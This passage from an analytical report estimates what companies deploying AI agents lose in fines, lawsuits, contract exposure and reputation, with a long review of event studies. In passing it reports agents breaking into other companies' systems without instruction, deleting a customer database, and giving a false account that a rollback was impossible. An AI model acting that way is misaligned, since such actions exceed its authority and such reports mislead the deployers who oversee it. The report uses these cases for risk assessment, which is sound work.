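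The lender Earnest's position was closer to a deployer's. In 2025 it paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had failed to test its AI lending model for unfair outcomes. None of these cases involved an agent acting beyond its instructions, so they are weak evidence of what such a failure would cost. Most were also against small companies. A fine as large as Luka's would be about 6% of the €80 million maximum for the firm with a turnover of €2 billion.

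Outside AI, fines can be far larger. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. That was about 1.1% of Meta's annual revenue, and the maximum is 4%. For the firm with €2 billion in revenue, 1.1% would be about €22 million, a more defensible estimate for a severe but plausible case than the €80 million maximum. However, this estimate rests on one fine for a deliberate, long-running practice at a very large company, and a regulator might treat an agent's accidental leak more leniently.

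### How a failure becomes a violation

The financial loss from an agent's mistake doesn't determine how many rules, if any, the mistake breaks. Liability depends largely on whether the rule requires someone to have been at fault.

Some legal duties are strict, meaning a company can breach them even if it was careful. US sanctions work this way in civil cases. Suppose the manufacturer whose agent sent $50 million to a fraudster is American, and the fraudster is on the sanctions list. The Treasury can impose a penalty of up to twice the payment, or $100 million, without showing that anyone at the company knew this. But if the violation is ordinary and the company reports it, the Treasury's guidelines start from a penalty of half the payment, capped at less than $200,000. The company's behaviour after the mistake can therefore greatly affect the penalty.

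Companies can also be fined for poor oversight. After Knight Capital's $440 million trading failure, the US securities regulator fined the firm $12 million, less than 3% of the direct loss, for lacking adequate controls on its orders. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a data leak alone doesn't prove that a company's security was inadequate, but that the company has to prove it was adequate. A deployer whose agent emails a customer list to a stranger would therefore need evidence of adequate security, such as tested limits on where the agent can send data. In a separate ruling that year, the court held that regulators can fine only intentional or negligent violations, though managers need not have known about them.

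Oversight records can also count against the deployer. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to competent people. If the approval logs show that reviewers accepted every proposal within two seconds, a regulator could argue that they did not exercise real oversight. The National Law Review advises companies to treat their monitoring and testing documents as future courtroom exhibits.

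Late or false incident reports are themselves violations. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a personal-data breach after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident. An agent can cause a false report by misinforming its deployer. Replit's coding agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible, and a deployer that passed a similar account on to an authority could be fined for giving incorrect information.

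Some prohibitions depend on intent. The AI Act now bans systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, but a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. The recitals to the 2026 amendment state that the ban doesn't cover accidental generation. If an agent produced such an image by mistake, the person depicted could still bring a claim against the deployer.

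### When a restriction costs more than a fine

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, both develops and deploys its driving system. On 5 November 2026 three of its driverless cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by changing Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from all California freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

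The California DMV blocked Waymo robotaxis from freeways because of repeated incidents. Waymo says the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions, but it had paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective work. A deployer that promises a repair and then has the same failure again should expect a harsher response than the first time.

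The freeway ban has no end date. Before the ban is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The cars still carry passengers on city streets, but losing the freeways can change routes, ride lengths and how the price compares with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

Waymo hasn't published what the ban costs it. The company was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles in late 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. If the ban loses it 10% of those rides at an average fare of $20, both of which are assumptions, Waymo would lose $2 million in revenue a month, or $12 million over six months. In two weeks, the ban would cost as much as the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE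 Act. Most of the lost revenue would be lost profit, because Waymo has already paid for the cars.

Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no jurisdiction. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company gave no date for resuming them. Because no authority ordered that part of the pause, the lost sales are an indirect loss under the definitions used here, like those of a retailer that closes its website to look for a fault. The incident therefore caused both regulatory and indirect losses, and counting only the regulatory part would understate the total.

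Statutes cap fines, but a restriction can cost a company up to roughly the value of the activity it stops. In the worst case, the company gives up the whole business, as General Motors did with its Cruise robotaxis after California suspended their permits. Companies that use AI without developing it can face bans too. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. To estimate this loss, a deployer can multiply the daily margin from the agent's work by the number of days the agent would plausibly be out of action, then add the cost of repairing the system and proving that the repair works.

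If a company ignores an order about an AI system that the European Commission's AI Office supervises directly, the office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until it complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, that is up to about €274,000 a day, or €8.2 million over 30 days. The office can also charge the company for the full cost of its investigation, and it must publish its decisions, naming the company.

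### Court awards

Court awards have no general cap, so the size of a claim depends on the harm. Trout and colleagues describe the most serious cases becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026.

In the Air Canada case, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. A British Columbia tribunal rejected both arguments and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

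The small award may understate a deployer's potential liability, because a chatbot can give the same invented policy to many customers. If this one had told 10,000 passengers the same thing, and each had lost the same amount, the damages would have come to about C$6.5 million. Few passengers would go to a tribunal individually over about C$650, so the total would depend largely on whether they could sue together.

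False statements about other people can lead to much larger claims. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is suing Google over AI-written search summaries that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company. The summaries came from a search feature rather than an agent, but an agent that writes emails or reports could make the same mistake. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the summary. Wolf River puts its lost sales for 2024 at $25 million and wants more than $110 million. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reported that the lost contracts were worth only hundreds of thousands of dollars when the suit was filed.

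A claim of this size isn't a good estimate of what a court would award. Lost sales overstate lost profit, since Wolf River didn't have to buy or install the panels, and it would have to show which customers left because of the summaries. Futurism's *Pants on Fire* explains that the company does have an advantage: it probably isn't famous enough to count as a public figure, so it needs to prove only that Google was negligent, not that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

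US law protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, but that protection probably doesn't extend to text that a company's own AI writes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that an AI company helps to create such text and so falls outside the protection. It also describes a 2026 ruling in which a Munich court treated Google's search summaries as the company's own statements and temporarily banned Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources, which was similar to Air Canada's failed argument about the rest of its website. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a US court refused to end a defamation suit against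 Google by the activist Robby Starbuck, without deciding who is right.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In complex cases, a court can presume part of what they would otherwise have to prove. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

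The directive applies mainly to developers and sellers. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it sells the product under its own name or modifies it substantially. This could include a company that builds an agent on another firm's model and offers it to customers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data that they don't use for work. The rental firms that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database couldn't have claimed under the directive, because they were businesses. They would have had to rely on their contracts or prove negligence.

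### Contracts that shift the loss

Contracts with AI vendors can leave a deployer paying for failures it didn't cause. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) warns that one large AI company's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Other vendors accept some liability but cap it. If the cap is one year's fees, a deployer that pays $60,000 a year and loses $2 million when the vendor's model fails can recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss. CrowdStrike's lawyers relied on a similar cap in its dispute with Delta.

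Liability clauses in a contract between a vendor and a deployer bind only those companies. A member of the public harmed by the agent can still sue the vendor, and the vendor may then try to recover the money from the deployer if the deployer promised to cover such losses (an indemnity). In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim directly against the company that supplied the hiring software. When estimating damage potential, a deployer should count recovery from its vendor only up to the amount the contract guarantees, and should add what it could owe under any indemnity it has given.

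An agent can also create legal obligations for its deployer. Nearly every US state has a law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. If the retailer's agent accepts an order for a $900 laptop at $9 and the retailer cancels it, the customer may have a claim for breach of contract. The claim's success would depend on the retailer's terms and on whether the customer should have noticed that the price was a mistake.

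### Fault when nobody ordered the act

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to, in some cases during training or testing. Most hacking laws weren't written for such breaches, because they generally punish people who mean to break in.

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. According to The Indian Express, several law firms have noted that no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. An appeals court ruled in August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a claim under the statute against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered customers' Amazon accounts. Those agents were acting for the customers, so the ruling doesn't settle how the statute applies to an agent that acts on nobody's behalf.

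Dickinson Wright cites a leading summary of US agency law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A victim can therefore argue that people are responsible for what their tools do. The company can reply that a tool has no intentions and that the people using it did not intend to break in. Both arguments may be right, in which case a criminal charge would fail but a civil negligence claim could still succeed.

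To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a real injury. The company can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, but that defence gets weaker with each public incident. A deployer that gave an agent broad credentials in 2024 could plausibly say it had never heard of agents breaking into other companies' systems, but that claim is no longer plausible for a deployer that does so in 2027. The same failure can therefore become more expensive over time, even if the agent and its permissions don't change.

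Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by blaming the technology itself. It can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury, or that others share the responsibility. Shared responsibility may be common, since a developer, a testing company and a deployer can each control part of the system. Meta, for example, attributes its model's breach to a configuration error by an outside firm that was testing the model.

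The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would judge deployers on whether they ignored an obvious risk of a break-in, rather than whether they intended one. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the hacking statute to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The bill isn't law, and President Trump has repeatedly opposed new AI regulation.

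A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Among other things, Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Such an order could cost a company that depends on releasing new models much more than a fine. A breach doesn't always lead to a claim, though. The head of Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into, has said he has no plans to sue.

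*Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that at an October 2026 panel for congressional staff, the former FTC official Aaron Rieke said the legal focus would be on the company's conduct rather than on the model. Speakers also warned that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model, or when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong. A typical deployer has less room to make these arguments, because even if nobody ordered the harmful act, somebody at the company chose the agent's task, gave it credentials and decided how closely to supervise it. A court can examine each of those decisions for negligence.

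## Reputational damage

Reputational loss is the most frequent harm to deployers in RealHarm, a collection of real failures of chatbots and similar systems, but it is hard to measure. For example, news media in many countries reported that Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice. Some readers may have booked with another airline as a result, but no court record shows how many.

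Reputational loss begins when people learn of a failure and think less of the company's competence or honesty. Customers buy less or expect lower prices. Staff leave, and the company pays more to replace them. Lenders raise their interest rates, partners look for someone else to work with, and investors pay less for the shares because they expect lower profits or more failures.

An AI failure doesn't have to be real to cause reputational damage. Perry and de Fontnouvelle's *Measuring Reputational Risk* (2005), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper, quotes a US regulatory definition of reputational risk that covers negative publicity "whether true or not". For example, the production company Mastiff could lose clients over the deleted season of *The Challenge Sverige* even if no AI agent was involved.

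Doubts about a company's honesty probably do more damage than doubts about its competence. Customers may believe a careless company when it announces a repair, but not if they think it is lying. A deployer can add doubts about its honesty after a failure, for example by repeating an agent's false account of what happened.

### Measuring the loss from a share price

Company accounts don't record lost trust, so economists usually estimate its cost from the share price. In principle, a listed company is worth today's value of all the profits investors expect it to make. If customers will leave or lenders will charge more, the company's value should fall as soon as investors realise this.

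An event study measures how far a share price moved beyond what the market predicted around an announcement. The researcher first finds the day on which the news broke and looks at the share's daily returns over roughly the previous year, stopping before the news could have leaked. These show how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return on day t is the part of the movement that this pattern doesn't explain:

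ARₜ = rₜ − (α + β × mₜ)

where rₜ is the share's return that day, mₜ is the market's return, β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its usual daily drift. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a window of a few days around the news, multiplies the total by the company's market value V and subtracts the announced loss L:

reputational loss = −V × (sum of ARₜ) − L

Suppose a listed travel company worth $2 billion announces that its agent has paid out $20 million in refunds the company did not owe. The company's α is practically zero and its β is 1.2. Over the three trading days around the news, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 4.2%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that, so the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $60 million. Subtracting the $20 million in refunds leaves a reputational loss of $40 million.

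Researchers usually report such results as a multiple of the announced loss, based on either the total fall in the company's value or the reputational loss alone. The travel company's value fell by three times the announced loss, so its multiple is three on the first measure and two on the second. If a study reports the total fall, a multiple of one means no reputational loss.

Tax also changes the result, because a loss reduces the company's tax bill. Perry and de Fontnouvelle assume a 35% rate, which lowers the refunds' cost to shareholders to $13 million and raises the reputational loss to $47 million.

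### Losses at banks and insurers

Most of the evidence comes from finance, where commercial databases have recorded operational losses for decades. Perry and de Fontnouvelle studied 115 losses that financial firms around the world announced between 1974 and 2004. They kept only announcements that surprised the market, gave an amount and didn't coincide with other company news. They estimated how much value a firm lost for each announced loss equal to 1% of its value.

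Firms' market value fell by about the amount of the loss when the cause was external, but by 2.4 to 3.0 times the loss, depending on the period measured, when the cause was fraud by their own people. The reputational part of the fall in fraud cases was therefore 1.4 to 2.0 times the loss. The result for external causes is less certain because only about 45 of the losses had one, and share prices are noisy enough to hide a modest effect in a sample of that size.

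Gillet, Hübner and Plunus (2010) reached a similar conclusion about fraud in *Operational Risk and Reputation in the Financial Industry*, which examined 154 events at European and US financial companies between 1990 and 2004. In cases of internal fraud, market value fell by more than the announced loss. The fall was also proportionally greater when the loss was a larger share of the company's annual profit.

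Cummins, Lewis and Wei (2006), in *The market value impact of operational loss events*, found that companies' market value fell by more than the loss itself, and not only after fraud. Their sample contains 403 events at US banks and 89 at US insurers from 1978 to 2003, each with a loss of at least $10 million. They controlled for movements in the market, the industry and interest rates. Their 2005 slides, *The Market Value Impact of Operational Risk Events*, estimated that each extra dollar of loss went with a fall in market value of about $3.60 to $5.30 at banks and $2.70 at insurers. The most important type of event in their data was misconduct towards clients, such as the price-fixing for which 37 brokerage firms paid $1 billion in 1997. The multiples therefore reflect misconduct towards customers more than mistakes.

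Sturm (2013), in *Operational and reputational risk in the European banking industry*, disagrees about what drives the damage, finding that the type of event mattered less than the company's characteristics. He studied 136 losses that European financial companies settled between 2000 and 2009. The companies' value fell by more than the loss, both when the news first broke and at the settlement. Companies with a lot of debt relative to their assets suffered more, perhaps because their lenders have less protection if further losses follow. A multiple taken from stronger companies may therefore understate the damage to a deployer with heavy debts.

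There is also some direct evidence that lenders react to operational losses. *Operational Risk and Reputation in Financial Institutions* (Barakat, Ashby and colleagues, 2019) reviews a study of 71 losses at 41 US financial companies, which found that the companies' bonds lost value. Shareholders absorb operational losses first, so bondholders rarely bear them, and the fall suggests that bondholders had come to trust the company less.

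Barakat and colleagues studied 305 announcements from 2010 to 2014. Reputational damage was greater when news reports used more negative wording or more language about lawsuits. The effect of lawsuit language disappeared when a regulator's statement or a final settlement gave investors firmer information. If this carries over to AI agents, two failures of the same size could do very different reputational damage, depending on how the news describes them. The PocketOS founder's headline that an agent had "confessed in writing" would probably draw more attention than a report of a database error.

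The largest multiples of direct loss come from the consulting firm McKinsey, whose *Response and resilience in operational-risk events* covers nearly 500 events at companies in North America and Europe. Over 120 days, returns to shareholders fell 2.7% behind those of comparable companies, a loss of $1.9 billion on average, or 3.7 times the average direct loss of $500 million. The article also includes an average of five times, with no explanation of the difference. In Europe, the fall reached ten times the direct loss, while in North America the reaction was about half as strong and more gradual.

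The split by industry matters more for most deployers. Market value fell by 14 times the reported loss at financial firms but by only 0.9 times the loss at other companies, so on average the other companies showed no sign of reputational damage. Financial firms may depend more on trust, but part of the gap arises because their losses were smaller relative to their market value. Market value fell by nearly 4% at financial firms and 1% at other companies, which implies losses of roughly 0.3% and 1.1% of market value.

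### Fines and false accounts

Misconduct usually becomes public in stages, from rumour to investigation to fine, and investors have to guess the penalty along the way. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studies a setting where this didn't happen. Until about 2011, the UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally kept investigations secret until they ended, then published the misconduct, the fine and the compensation together. From 341 announcements, the paper uses 40 that concerned listed companies, had not leaked and came with complete figures.

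Over three days, the companies' shares fell by 1.68% more than market movements predicted. Fines averaged 0.15% of market value and compensation 0.12%, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41%. That is about nine times the fines, the figure people usually quote, but only about five times the fines and compensation together. The paper's conclusion applies the nine-times figure to the combined total, which its own averages don't support.

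Armour and colleagues also found that the reputational loss depended on who was harmed. It was 2.31% of market value in the 26 cases where the company had harmed its customers or investors. In the 14 cases where it had harmed others, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering, the shares didn't fall significantly. Customers learn little about how a bank will treat them from hearing that it missed a money launderer.

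The size of the fine didn't predict the size of the reputational loss, so multiplying an expected fine by nine misuses the study. A percentage of market value fits the findings better. For the travel company, 2.31% is about $46 million, whether the fine is $1 million or $5 million. Smaller companies tended to lose a larger percentage, and the average company in the sample was worth more than £23 billion, so the travel company could lose more than 2.31%.

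*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 US enforcement actions for false accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. The 384 companies with enough data to break down their losses together lost $152.5 billion of market value on the days when news of their cases came out.

Part of that loss wasn't reputational. Fines and shareholder lawsuits came to about $13.6 billion, and another $37.4 billion was a correction of share prices that the false accounts had inflated. In Karpoff and colleagues' example, a company has assets of $100, which the market values at one and a half times that amount. If managers report $110, the company's value rises from $150 to $165. When the truth comes out, it falls back by $15, which only removes the inflation. The same correction would follow if a bookkeeping agent invented sales and the company published them in good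 faith.

The remaining $101.5 billion is the reputational loss, about seven and a half times the legal penalties. It includes some costs that this report counts as direct loss, such as managers' time and new controls. More importantly, the study measures how investors reacted to companies that had misled them, and an agent's mistake isn't comparable unless the deployer hides it.

The studies use different multiples, which explains part of the spread in their results:

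| Study | Sample | What the multiple compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and de Fontnouvelle | 115 losses at financial firms | Total fall in value to announced loss | About 1 for external causes, 2.4 to 3.0 for internal fraud |
| Cummins and colleagues | 403 bank and 89 insurer events, US | Total fall in value to each extra dollar of loss | About 3.6 to 5.3 for banks, 2.7 for insurers |
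| McKinsey | Nearly 500 events, all industries | Total fall over 120 days to reported loss | 3.7 overall, 10 in Europe, 0.9 outside finance |
| Armour and colleagues | 40 UK sanctions | Reputational loss to fines | About 9, or 5 with compensation included |
| Karpoff and colleagues | 384 US companies with false accounts | Reputational loss to legal penalties | About 7.5 |

These figures are all averages, but damage potential depends on the largest plausible loss, which for reputational damage can be as much as the value of the whole company. In Karpoff and colleagues' data, about half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended.

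### Whether an agent's failure looks like bad luck or bad control

The multiple for an agent's failure, meaning the fall in the company's market value divided by the direct loss, depends on which type of loss event the failure resembles. Taken literally, the categories suggest a low multiple, because a refund agent that misapplies a rule is a failed internal process, not a fraud. Perry and de Fontnouvelle tested internal losses other than fraud as a separate group and couldn't show that market value fell by more than the loss itself.

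Their explanation of the fraud result suggests a higher multiple. Investors may treat an external loss as a one-off but take internal fraud as a sign of poor controls, and so expect more losses. An agent that could send out $20 million with no limit is also a sign of poor controls, even though nobody was dishonest. The company probably runs other agents on the same model, with permissions that the same managers approved, so investors have the same reason to expect a repeat.

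An attack from outside is also hard to classify as purely external. The thief who emptied the wallet linked to Grok was an outsider, so a database of operational losses would probably record the case as external fraud. But Bankr's developers had removed the block that prevented this kind of attack, and anyone who learned that would blame the company's controls. The CrowdStrike outage was close to a purely external event for Delta, since it hit thousands of companies at once. Even so, customers could judge Delta by its recovery, which took much longer than other airlines'.

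So the category depends largely on what journalists and investigators find out about the deployer's controls after the failure. For the travel company's $20 million of refunds, the difference is large:

- If investors see an external event, value falls by about $20 million and there is no reputational loss.
- If they react as they do to internal fraud, value falls by $48 million to $60 million, of which $28 million to $40 million is reputational.

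An estimate of damage potential should use the higher figures unless the deployer can show that it had ordinary safeguards, such as a payment limit, a reviewer and logs. However, the higher figures come from banks, and McKinsey's result for other industries suggests they may be too high for a travel company.

The multiple could also be lower, because a company can switch off a faulty agent in a minute and add a limit the same day, but changing a dishonest culture takes much longer. If investors believe the repair works, they have less reason to expect further losses. This argument is weaker after a second failure of the same kind.

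The distinction between customers and outsiders may also work differently for agents. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim is a third party, so based on the UK results we would expect no reputational loss. But the deployer's customers may reasonably wonder what the agent could do with their own data, because unlike the bank's customers in the money-laundering cases, they have learned something about the risk to themselves.

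Perry and de Fontnouvelle proposed a test that could show whether a company's shares fall after a loss because customers are leaving or because investors expect more losses from poor controls. If customers are leaving, rivals' shares should rise because the rivals gain business. If investors only expect more losses, rivals' shares shouldn't move. With agents, rivals' shares could also fall because the rivals run the same model. In that case, investors have lowered their opinion of the technology, and the loss isn't specific to one deployer's reputation.

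### Studies of AI failures

Only a few event studies cover AI, and none of those described here isolates agents. The most useful, *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), covers 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' market value. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than earlier ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Many agent failures, such as a wrong price or a wrong refund, are accuracy failures.

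*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger fall, with an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. That is more than twelve times the fall that followed the UK sanctions, and it would cost the travel company about $420 million. But the study covers only five US firms, so a steep fall at one of them could account for most of the average. The firms with incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, which could have lowered their share prices regardless of the incidents. The 21% figure is therefore too unreliable for a deployer to use in an estimate.

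They also found that other financial firms' shares fell by 0.13% over three days. The fall is tiny, but one would expect it if investors partly blamed the technology.

Disclosing the risk in advance seems to reduce the market's reaction to an AI incident. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiang and others that found smaller share price reactions when companies had done so. This fits Perry and de Fontnouvelle's finding that internal fraud did the most damage, more than six times the announced loss, at firms whose shareholders had strong rights. Investors in those firms probably expected better controls, so the fraud surprised them more. An event study measures only the loss that investors did not expect. If they already assume that a company's agents will sometimes fail, the price will hardly move when one does, because it already reflects part of the loss.

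Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether investors price in AI risk before any incident. She sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk by topic and measured how strongly each company's shares moved with news on each topic. Of four groups of risk, only misinformation had a reliable link with returns. The shares most exposed to it earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least exposed, after the usual adjustments. Her result concerns news about AI in general, so it doesn't measure what a company loses when its own system fails.

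The available incident records make better studies difficult. Of the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involve no company that files with the US securities regulator. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents they could match to filings, and a single failure rarely moves the share price of a company that size. OpenAI has more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, but no filings to match. For 865 of the 1,901 matched incidents, the only date is the one under which a database listed the event, and a three-day window around the wrong date misses the price reaction.

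### What else moves the price

When a company's shares fall by more than the announced loss, the excess includes the fines investors expect and the sales they think the disruption will cost, as well as reputational damage. Suppose investors in the travel company expect a $15 million fine and $5 million of bookings lost while the site was down. Then only $20 million of the $40 million excess is reputational, and the rest is regulatory and indirect loss. Armour and colleagues avoided much of this problem because the fines they studied were already known. Most event studies can't, so a deployer that adds a full share-price estimate to its other losses will count some of them twice.

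Random price movement is a bigger problem for any single company. If the travel company's shares typically move by 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, they will typically drift by about 2.6% over three days (1.5% × √3). That is $52 million, more than the whole reputational loss in the example. Over 120 trading days, the typical drift is about 16%, or roughly $330 million. McKinsey could detect an average fall of 2.7% because averaging hundreds of companies removes most of this noise. A single company usually can't measure its reputational loss from its own share price.

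Even averages can mislead if the statistical test underestimates the noise. News makes a share more volatile for a few days, and one piece of news can hit many companies at once. The 37 brokers that settled together in 1997 are closer to one observation than to 37. Cummins and colleagues corrected for such clusters. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint that covers 2012 to 2022, adjusts for both problems and finds no statistically significant fall across the market as a whole. This result is a reason for caution in AI research, because data breaches and hacks are among the incidents most similar to agent failures, and earlier studies had found that they reduced share prices.

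The estimated loss also depends on the index used for comparison. Brattle, an economic consultancy that works on securities class actions, points out in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) that bad news about one technology company can raise a rival's share price. If the researcher's industry index includes that rival, the index rises, which makes the company's predicted return too high and its abnormal fall look larger than it was. If the news lowers share prices across the industry, the abnormal fall looks smaller than it was.

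The samples are also selective. Cummins and colleagues included only losses of at least $10 million, and Perry and de Fontnouvelle had to drop lawsuits, whose cost is unknown on the day of filing. A small failure that never reaches the press does no reputational damage, so a multiple estimated from large, public losses will be too high for it.

### Alphabet's $100 billion

The best-known figure for reputational damage from AI has most of these problems. On 8 February 2023, Reuters reported a mistake in an advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years before. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. *When AI Fails, What Works?* cites a fall of this size among the financial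 effects of AI incidents and links it to criticism of the company's technical readiness.

The direct loss from the mistake was practically nothing, so expressing the fall in Google's market value as a multiple of it would be meaningless. The whole market also fell by about 1% that day, which accounts for about $15 billion of Google's fall. More importantly, Microsoft had presented a version of Bing with OpenAI's technology the day before, and Google's own AI search event that day disappointed many investors. The fall probably reflected a fear that Google would lose its lead in search. The wrong answer may have strengthened that fear, but we can't separate the two effects using a daily share price.

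By the middle of May, Alphabet's shares were above their price from before the mistake. Good news in the meantime could have hidden a lasting loss, so the company's sales are a better check on whether customers left. Revenue rose from about $283 billion in 2022 to $307 billion in 2023. Some customers may still have left, but nothing like $100 billion of lost business appeared in that year's accounts. Including the one-day fall in an estimate of damage potential would count investors' anxiety about a whole industry as a cost of one wrong sentence.

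### Companies without a share price

Many deployers have no listed shares, so their reputational loss can't be measured from a fall in share price. Cummins and colleagues left out 288 of 691 bank events and 152 of 241 insurer events because the companies weren't publicly traded. Unlisted companies have to look separately at each way people change how they deal with them.

Customer records are usually the best source for estimating reputational loss. In the example of the booking company whose agent deleted a table, about 2,000 customers left because of the news. At $600 of lost margin each, the company lost $1.2 million, compared with $180,000 from customers who left because of the outage. Higher borrowing costs are easier to check because a loan agreement states the interest rate. If the company's bank raises the rate on a $20 million loan by half a percentage point at the next renewal,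 the company pays another $100,000 a year. It would have to rule out a general rise in rates before attributing the increase to the incident.

Counting by channel misses potential customers who never signed up. A traveller who reads about the deleted table and chooses a rival does not appear in the company's records. The company can roughly estimate these losses by comparing new sign-ups with those in the months before the news, or in regions where few people heard it. A listed company can do the same, and for a single failure these comparisons will often be more informative than its share price.

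## Which kind of loss is largest: what incident and insurance data show

Share-price studies measure how much value a company loses overall, so they can't show whether lost trust usually costs more than wrong payments, outages or fines. Sources that cover several kinds of loss can compare them, but they disagree. In a collection of public chatbot failures, reputational harm is by far the most common kind. In cyber-insurance claims, extortion accounts for most of the money. In banks' loss records, more than half of the money comes from misconduct towards clients. These differences come more from how each source selects events than from AI, and nobody has published a large dataset of the monetary losses that deployers' own agents caused.

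Some sources count incidents while others add up money, and this difference alone can reverse a ranking of loss types. Suppose the shop's refund agent makes 1,000 overpayments of $50 in a year and gives one customer advice that ends in a $200,000 settlement. The overpayments are direct losses, and they account for 1,000 of the 1,001 incidents but only $50,000 of the $250,000 lost.

### Public chatbot failures

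*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from social media, major news websites and the AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies mostly on press reports. It kept 68 conversations between a person and a chatbot or similar text system. Each had to show a failure that could harm the deployer, be mostly or entirely public, and have credible evidence that it was real.

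Each incident has a single label, for the kind of harm with the most critical consequence for the business. The label was reputational damage in 87% of cases, legal liability in just over 10% and financial loss in two cases, which fits a split of 59, 7 and 2 conversations. A single label leaves out any other harm the incident caused. Air Canada's case is classed as legal, for example, although the airline also received bad press around the world.

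One of the two financial cases is the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after the Bard advertisement, which wasn't a direct loss. If Le Jeune and colleagues had added up money instead of counting incidents, that case would have far exceeded the other 67 combined, and financial loss would have ranked first.

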